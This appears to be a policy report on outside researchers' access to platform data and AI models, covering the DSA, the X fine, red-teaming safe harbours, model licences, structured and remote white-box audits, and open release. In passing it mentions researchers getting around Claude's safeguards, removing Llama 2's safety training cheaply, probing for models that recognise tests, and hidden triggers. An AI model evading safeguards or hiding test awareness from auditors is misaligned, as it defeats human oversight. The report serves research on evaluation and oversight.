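Few researchers have requested data through the DSA's route for vetted researchers. In a survey by the Irish regulator before the route opened, 103 researchers expected to make 602 requests in the first year (Mason Hayes & Curran, *The DSA two year on and what's next*). By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after it opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access yet (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

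That was still true in September. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, listed further obstacles. Researchers studying several platforms must apply separately for each one. They must also guess what data a company holds, because the catalogues that platforms have to publish are still superficial. Platforms have argued that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly, but Weller pointed out that the platforms sell much of the same data.

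### The €120 million fine

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. The decision covered three breaches: the misleading design of X's blue checkmark, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to public data (eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The obstacles to researchers' access accounted for €40 million of the fine.

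The reasoning became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives posted a partly redacted copy and presented it as evidence of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, went through the section on researchers. The Commission rejected several of X's main positions:

| What X did | How the Commission answered |
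|---|---|
| Rejected researchers based outside the EU, citing data protection | The research must help explain risks in the EU, but the researcher can work anywhere |
| Required research to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU | A study can include other countries if this helps explain risks in the EU |
| Steered rejected applicants towards its paid API | Charging researchers without offering a dedicated alternative unlawfully restricts access |
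| Banned automated collection of public posts in its terms of service | The ban directly contradicts the Act |

X had also put few resources into handling requests. For the first five months it had no defined process and approved nobody. It told the Commission that three employees worked part-time on applications. It sometimes took more than a month to answer researchers but required them to answer within two weeks.

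X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024. This is the only figure the committee or X left unredacted, and some accounts wrongly give it as X's overall acceptance rate.

X, its parent company and Musk challenged the decision in the EU's courts in February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X also submitted a compliance plan, which the Commission accepted on 16 July. The company promised free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions, and new terms that let them scrape public data. A board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X would have its compliance audited (European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). X has until January 2027 to make the changes.

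### A right that researchers can enforce themselves

Researchers can sometimes sue for data instead of waiting for the European Commission to act. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, asked X for its public data to look for coordinated manipulation before Hungary's 2026 election, and sued when X refused. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide the data through its API, without quotas, until 30 June.

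Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) give the winning side's account of the ruling in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. They work for the organisation and for the legal group that supported its case. X had argued that only individuals can be researchers, and that this applicant was "an activist organization with political objectives". The court rejected both arguments and held that the Act gives researchers a right of their own, which they can enforce in court.

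The court's decision to let the researchers sue in Germany may matter just as much, because X has its EU base in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. The judges allowed this by treating the refusal of data as a civil wrong. Other German courts do not have to follow the ruling, and the same organisation had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to ask for an urgent order.

These rules will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional obligations (Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Researchers will then be able to request data about ChatGPT by both routes, and might ask for records of which sources it showed its users. The Act does not mention model weights, and nobody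 has yet tested whether a request could include access to them.

### Safe harbours for testing AI models

Outsiders can test a closed AI model through an ordinary account, but the developer's terms of service may forbid the most useful tests. For example, terms commonly ban attempts to get around safeguards, and Ahmed and colleagues had to get around them to extract most of a *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Companies have a legitimate reason for such rules, because a researcher trying to obtain dangerous instructions looks much like a criminal doing the same.

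A company can stop a study by banning the researcher's account, without a lawsuit. The artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills, and Midjourney suspended his account. The company had also warned in its terms that it would pursue users whose deliberate copyright infringement cost it money.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who do good-faith research and report problems responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Developers could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers, to keep criminals from claiming the same protection. They could also give anyone they suspend a proper appeal.

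Both protections are necessary because a researcher with only the first could still lose access halfway through a study. Some developers already had programmes for selected researchers, but Longpre and colleagues objected that a company could use such a programme to favour people unlikely to criticise it.

Companies had only partly adopted legal protections for outside researchers at the time. OpenAI had extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. Anthropic and Meta also offered some protection, mainly for security research, but they reserved the right to judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers whose findings embarrass the company can't rely much on that protection.

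In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a proposal to exempt AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control of their own services, not from this law. Companies could suspend researchers' accounts, for example, and an exemption would not have restored them.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) added proposals borrowed from software security. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format, developers would run disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a central body would pass each report to every company affected. Many flaws occur in several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the others exposed.

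### What open-weight licences forbid

Researchers who download a model do not need an account, but they still have to accept its licence. Some developers impose conditions that affect research:

| Licence | Condition that matters to researchers |
|---|---|
| MIT, used for DeepSeek-R1, and Apache 2.0, used for gpt-oss and OLMo 2 | No restriction on research |
| Mistral Research License | Non-commercial research only |
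| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | No use of the model's output to improve other language models |
| Llama 4 | No rights for individuals or companies based in the EU |
| Nvidia Open Model License, 2025 version | Rights end if the user disables a safety guardrail without a similar replacement |

None of these licences forbids publishing test results. The Llama 4 restriction is the broadest, since it leaves researchers living in the EU without permission to run the model. Nvidia's condition could affect experiments that remove a model's refusals to see what it would otherwise do. Meta relaxed its rule on outputs with Llama 3.1, allowing developers to train other models on them if the new models' names begin with "Llama".

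A model derived from another can be subject to the original model's licence as well as its own. For example, DeepSeek-R1-70B, whose forbidden topics researchers have mapped, is subject to Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 as well as DeepSeek's. Meta could in principle sue someone who broke its licence, but it could not disable their copy of the model.

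## How could outside auditors get controlled access to frontier systems?

Structured access lets outsiders test a private model on the company's own servers. In pilots, outsiders have used it to query a closed model and to analyse a platform's records. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have had white-box access to a closed frontier model, and companies still set most of the terms of access.

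### Sharing the tool but not the file

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them a copy of its weights. The developer controls who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from removing those controls by altering or copying the model. To keep a model from giving medical diagnoses, for example, a developer could refuse access to anyone who wanted it for that purpose, instead of removing medical texts from the training data.

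A company that hosts a model can record how people use it, disable abilities that prove dangerous and close accounts. It can do none of this once it has given someone the model's weights, and the recipient can pass them on.

Shevlane mainly wanted to prevent misuse by customers, and gave OpenAI's GPT-3 service as an early example of controlled access. But the chapter also suggested that academics could study a private model's internals without receiving a copy of the model, which is the kind of access many auditors want.

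### What researchers need

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. About half of the papers (32) studied models that the researchers or their employers had built. Another 22 used open models, and only six relied on an API alone.

An API was enough for five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety, but for none of the 25 that tried to explain how models work internally. The sample probably overstates how much of the research insiders do, because the search began with papers from five AI companies and research groups.

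In the interviews, seven academics said that access often determined which projects they took on. Eight researchers complained that companies did not provide basic facts about their models. One author published a paper attributing a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned that the model had received no such training.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API" for trusted outsiders, with five features:

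- clear information about which model is answering, how large it is and how the company trained it
- the score or probability of each possible token, and control over how the software picks one
- old versions that stay available after newer ones come out
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of the method
- families of related models, such as one model in several sizes or before and after fine-tuning.

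A company could provide all five kinds of access on the list without releasing any weights. The list leaves out access to activations, which research on models' internals usually requires. The researchers interviewed thought methods for studying internals would be especially valuable for safety testing if they matured, but disagreed about how likely that was.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues surveyed the kinds of access that companies had given outside evaluators and that researchers had proposed, then sorted them into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

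| Level | What evaluators receive | What they can do with it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box access before release, including versions without safety training or filters, the model's written reasoning, and basic facts about its training data | Find obvious dangers, and tell a refusal from a lack of ability | Weaknesses in the filters, and a model that will help with harmful requests |
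| 2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, the filters' responses, and a detailed account of the company's own tests | Bring out hidden abilities, measure results more precisely, and aim attacks at the safeguards | Parts of the model's design, and methods for getting around its safeguards |
| 3 | Activations, fine-tuning by any method, a breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports | Look for concealed abilities or deception, and check the company's claims | Training methods, and possibly enough information to reconstruct some of the weights |

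Even the first level gives evaluators much more access than an ordinary chatbot user has, because it lets them switch off the filters and question a version of the model that does not refuse requests. All three levels allow at least 20 business days for the work.

Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates and the second for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. The third could be suitable when the results determine whether a company releases a model. They consider the second level "clearly within reach" for frontier companies now.

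They also argue that one kind of access cannot replace another. They write that a hidden trigger would be very hard to find through queries, even if evaluators had all the training data. That may be too pessimistic, since Lamerton and Roger's AI monitor picked out suspicious examples in the training data when queries had failed. An independent audit also requires permission to publish the findings, which none of the three levels covers.

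### How a remote white-box audit would work

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a closed model recognises tests without mentioning it. The auditor has a probe that looks for signs of this in the activations. A remote audit could take six steps:

1. The company provides a harmless stand-in, such as a small open model with a similar structure. The auditor uses it to write and correct the code.
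2. The auditor submits the code and explains its purpose. In this case, it would give the model 1,000 prompts, apply the probe to one layer and calculate how often the probe detected recognition.
3. The company checks that the code does not copy the weights, collect private data or send anything elsewhere.
4. The code runs on the company's servers, beside the model. The activations stay there.
5. A filter checks the output. It lets through the agreed percentages and blocks anything else, such as raw activations or passages of training text.
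6. The auditor receives the percentages and a record of which version of the model produced them.

These steps adapt the workflow of PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined that researchers have used to study platforms' private data. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, already lets researchers read and change a model's activations by sending code to shared servers, which saves them the cost of hardware. It does not have to keep the weights secret, because the models it hosts are open-weight.

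Limiting the size of each audit's output protects the weights well. A model with 800 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 1.6 trillion bytes. If each audit could return only 1,000 bytes, someone would need 1.6 billion audits to smuggle out the whole model.

Small outputs can still reveal trade secrets. A language model's last layer turns a list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If that list had only two numbers, every set of scores could be calculated by scaling and adding two typical sets, even with 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary. An evaluator who sees enough scores can therefore work out how long the list is, which indicates how large the model is. Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered details of a model's design from token probabilities. A company might respond by rounding the scores or limiting how many an auditor can see, but this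 would make the audit somewhat less precise.

### Keeping the auditor's questions secret

Auditors need secrecy too, so that a company cannot train its model on their questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without such protection, evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust.

A secure enclave can let an auditor test a developer's model while keeping both the model and the test questions private. It is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, and it issues a certificate showing which code it ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic put a model into the enclave, and the institute put in a set of biology questions.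 Both approved the evaluation code, and neither could see what the other had supplied. The evaluation took less than two hours.

This was only a trial run, using public questions and GPT-2, a model anyone can download. Beers and Toner expect that adapting the method to the largest models will take significant engineering work. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved must be online at the same time.

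In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a similar test of a proprietary model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. Google wanted to avoid benchmark contamination, which probably inflated Qwen's results on MATH-500.

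The Google test improved on the GPT-2 trial because both the model and the evaluators' prompts were private. But it used one of Google's smaller models and did not let the evaluators examine the model's internals.

The same approach can work for training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a pilot in which outsiders ran their own tests on a non-public dataset held by EleutherAI. The pilot was meant to show that the method works, not to find faults in the data.

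### The Christchurch Call pilots

The most complete test of remote auditing so far involved recommender systems. In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Governments and technology companies then formed the Christchurch Call, a commitment to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Members agreed to examine whether algorithms steer people towards such material, but struggled to settle how to let outsiders study those algorithms.

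In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced a project to solve this problem with OpenMined's software. Twitter had already planned with OpenMined to let outsiders repeat its study of political amplification, first with artificial data and later with the real records.

Twitter's part ran into trouble when Elon Musk took over the company within weeks and fired people from its team for machine-learning ethics and transparency, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *What does Elon Musk’s Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2022). By the time the first phase ended in November 2023, OpenMined had installed its software at only two platforms, LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website.

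Dailymotion loaded records of its recommendations onto a secure server and gave researchers invented data in the same format. The researchers used the invented data to write their code, then submitted the code with an explanation of what they wanted to find out. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real records.

Four researchers used the system to analyse more than 80 million records in total from the two platforms without seeing any of them, according to *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025). The table combines that paper's account with those from Beers and Toner; OpenDP, whose privacy software the researchers used; and OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*.

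| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 70 million rows, each showing the top post in a user's feed for one session | Videos' titles and tags, and how heavily the algorithm recommended them |
| Main question | How does the algorithm distribute job postings across industries? | Does the algorithm favour sexually suggestive videos? |
| Reported result | It spread content more evenly than Dailymotion's algorithm did | It did not disproportionately favour highly suggestive videos, and the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations |

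LinkedIn also required differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each result so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data were included. It guarantees that:

chance of a result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without it

The number ε controls how much a result can reveal. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely. LinkedIn's data managers set a fixed privacy budget for each researcher, and every query uses up some of it.

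Suppose a researcher asks how many people saw a certain post, with ε set at 0.1. The software would typically change the answer by about 10 (1 ÷ 0.1). That hardly matters if the true number is 100,000, but it makes a count of 20 almost useless. The method therefore suits broad patterns better than small groups or rare content. This could be a problem for studying extremist videos if few people watch them.

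According to the British case study, all queries on both platforms had this protection, but Wagh and colleagues report that Dailymotion instead approved each request by hand.

The findings are modest. If a small share of videos receives most recommendations, the reason could be that viewers like them, that the algorithm favours videos that are already popular, or both. LinkedIn and Dailymotion carry very different content, so comparing them does not show which algorithm is fairer. The researchers worked with logs the companies had prepared and could not check them for gaps like the one in Facebook's data. None of the questions OpenMined lists concerned terrorist or extremist content, which was the original reason for the project.

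The pilots were more successful as a test of the method. Dailymotion and the researchers avoided the extensive legal review that sharing the data would have required. OpenMined's case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. Two willing platforms are thin evidence for such a broad claim, and OpenMined was assessing its own software. All four people who wrote the project's technical report are listed under OpenMined in the later paper by Wagh and colleagues. At the time of the case study, other organisations could not yet use PySyft on private data without OpenMined's help.

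### What evaluators of frontier models receive

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed official guidance on access. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues believe these three standards match their three levels of access, though they acknowledge the code is open to interpretation.

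The table compares the code, as they read it, with what they found companies doing in January 2026.

| | What companies should provide under the code | What evaluators had received |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Often much less, including a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Model version | For monitoring after release, the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning | Usually black-box access, sometimes with the reasoning |
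| Information | The system prompt, training data and earlier test results, where appropriate | Limited information that evaluators often could not verify, and no detailed account of the training data |

A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but it rarely leaves time to design new tests, repeat ones that failed or build tools suited to a particular model. Even the UK government's AI Security Institute, one of the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, had only this short period rather than the recommended time.

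Government institutes have had deeper access when testing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and told them how the filters worked and which weaknesses the companies already knew about. This helped the testers find flaws faster than by guessing.

Some outside reviews rely on the company's own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Because repeating that work would have been expensive, the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. Expert reviewers can catch a badly designed test, but they may not notice a problem that the company's records leave out.

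In another case, OpenAI told METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This was useful to METR, but the group had to trust that OpenAI's statement was accurate.

Evaluators have begun to set their own minimum conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires enough technical access for evaluators to assess what they are examining. It also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known weaknesses where relevant. The Forum thinks evaluators should be able to fine-tune any model that ordinary customers can. If evaluators all ask for the same terms, they may find it easier to turn down tests too shallow to be worth much.

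### Theft, trade secrets and cost

Companies have reasons to be cautious. An evaluator could leak a method for getting around the safeguards, or plan a cyberattack using a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Someone who works for several AI companies could also carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use. They can keep the weights on their own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts that open only what the work requires, and record everything the evaluators do. For the most sensitive documents, they can provide a supervised reading room. Confidentiality agreements can also help, but broad ones could stop auditors from publishing their findings.

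RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, studied the security of outside access to closed frontier models. According to a summary by Smart Thinking (2026), RUSI's recommendations include ensuring that security concerns do not prevent safety-critical evaluations and agreeing on common access levels.

Access also takes up staff time and computing power, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. If a developer keeps changing its model during those 20 days, the evaluators will have tested something other than the final product. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to handle each evaluation and use standard terms to avoid negotiating every time. These measures would save some effort but would not settle which version to test.

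### Who decides what auditors may ask?

Technology cannot make an auditor independent if the company can refuse the audit. OpenMined's case study criticises research APIs designed by companies, because a company can build one that supports only the audits it likes. PySyft allows a much wider range of questions by letting researchers write their own code. But Beers and Toner point out that in every deployment so far, the system's owner could reject any question.

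A company needs to read auditors' code to make sure it will not leak anything, but reading it can reveal what the auditors are looking for. OpenMined is developing ways to keep the code private as well. The company would then depend on automatic limits on the output, and would probably allow fewer kinds of result.

Several proposals would let someone other than the AI company decide which researchers get access. Beers and Toner favour laws that require companies to cooperate with important research. They cite a proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects and social media companies would have to supply the data. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended an independent body to manage researchers' access to AI models. Responding to the criticism that structured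 access concentrates power in AI companies, Shevlane wrote that governments could regulate access decisions or developers could hand them to others. The Digital Services Act already takes such decisions out of platforms' hands for their non-public data, though the process is slow.

Delaying outside access may do more harm as companies' internal models improve. *Model access for third-parties*, a post on an online forum, warns that the gap between the models employees can use and those available to outsiders may grow. It argues that outside safety researchers need equal access so they can use the most capable models for safety work.

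### Should vetted researchers be able to download the weights?

A company could instead send the weights to a small group of approved researchers, who could choose their tests in private and run them as often as they liked. The company could not watch the researchers work or stop them partway through.

The main danger of giving researchers a copy of the model is that one careless or dishonest recipient can make it public for good. In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Researchers would also need powerful computers and time to set up the model. Their copy could soon be out of date too, as OpenMined notes in its case study, because the company may keep changing the version that customers use.

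| | Remote access on the company's servers | Download for vetted researchers | Full open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can audit the model? | People approved by the company or a regulator | People approved by the company or a regulator | Anyone with enough expertise and computing power |
| Can the company block a particular test? | Yes, unless a law prevents it | Not in practice | Not in practice |
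| Can the company withdraw access? | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| Can auditors test the model that customers use? | Yes, if the company connects them to it | Only until the company changes its version | Only if the hosted product uses the same weights |

For the most capable models, remote access seems better than downloading the weights if auditors can fine-tune the model and read its activations, and if someone other than the company can approve their requests. Without those conditions, auditors could do much more with downloaded weights.

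### The case for releasing the weights to everyone

Tse and colleagues argue that open release lets many more people evaluate a model, including regulators, civil society groups and developers who build on it. Testers can also attack the model with the same tools that criminals would use, which makes their assessment of the danger more realistic. Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, helped write their framework, so it has an interest in the argument. But most of the outside discoveries about memorised books, contaminated tests and emergent misalignment depended on weights that anyone could download.

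The same framework acknowledges that after release, a developer cannot see who is misusing the model, and any repair works only if other people choose to install it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the safety of altered copies that people may share.

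Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could download models of limited ability made for learning. Researchers and businesses would have to register for more capable ones. The most powerful models would stay on controlled servers, where vetted organisations could use them and auditors would have structured access. National safety institutes or a standards body, rather than developers, would decide each model's tier.

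In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also reject a simple choice between open and closed. They would let developers publish weights only if there were credible evidence that the developers could reduce the risks enough. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argue that waiting for proof of harm could be a serious mistake. In contrast, a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, which Toh and Jain cite, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks as models improved.

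A developer that is unsure about the risks has a reason to start with controlled access, because it cannot take back the weights once it publishes them. It can still publish them later if auditors find no serious danger. The drawback of waiting is that fewer people can look for problems while customers are already using the model.
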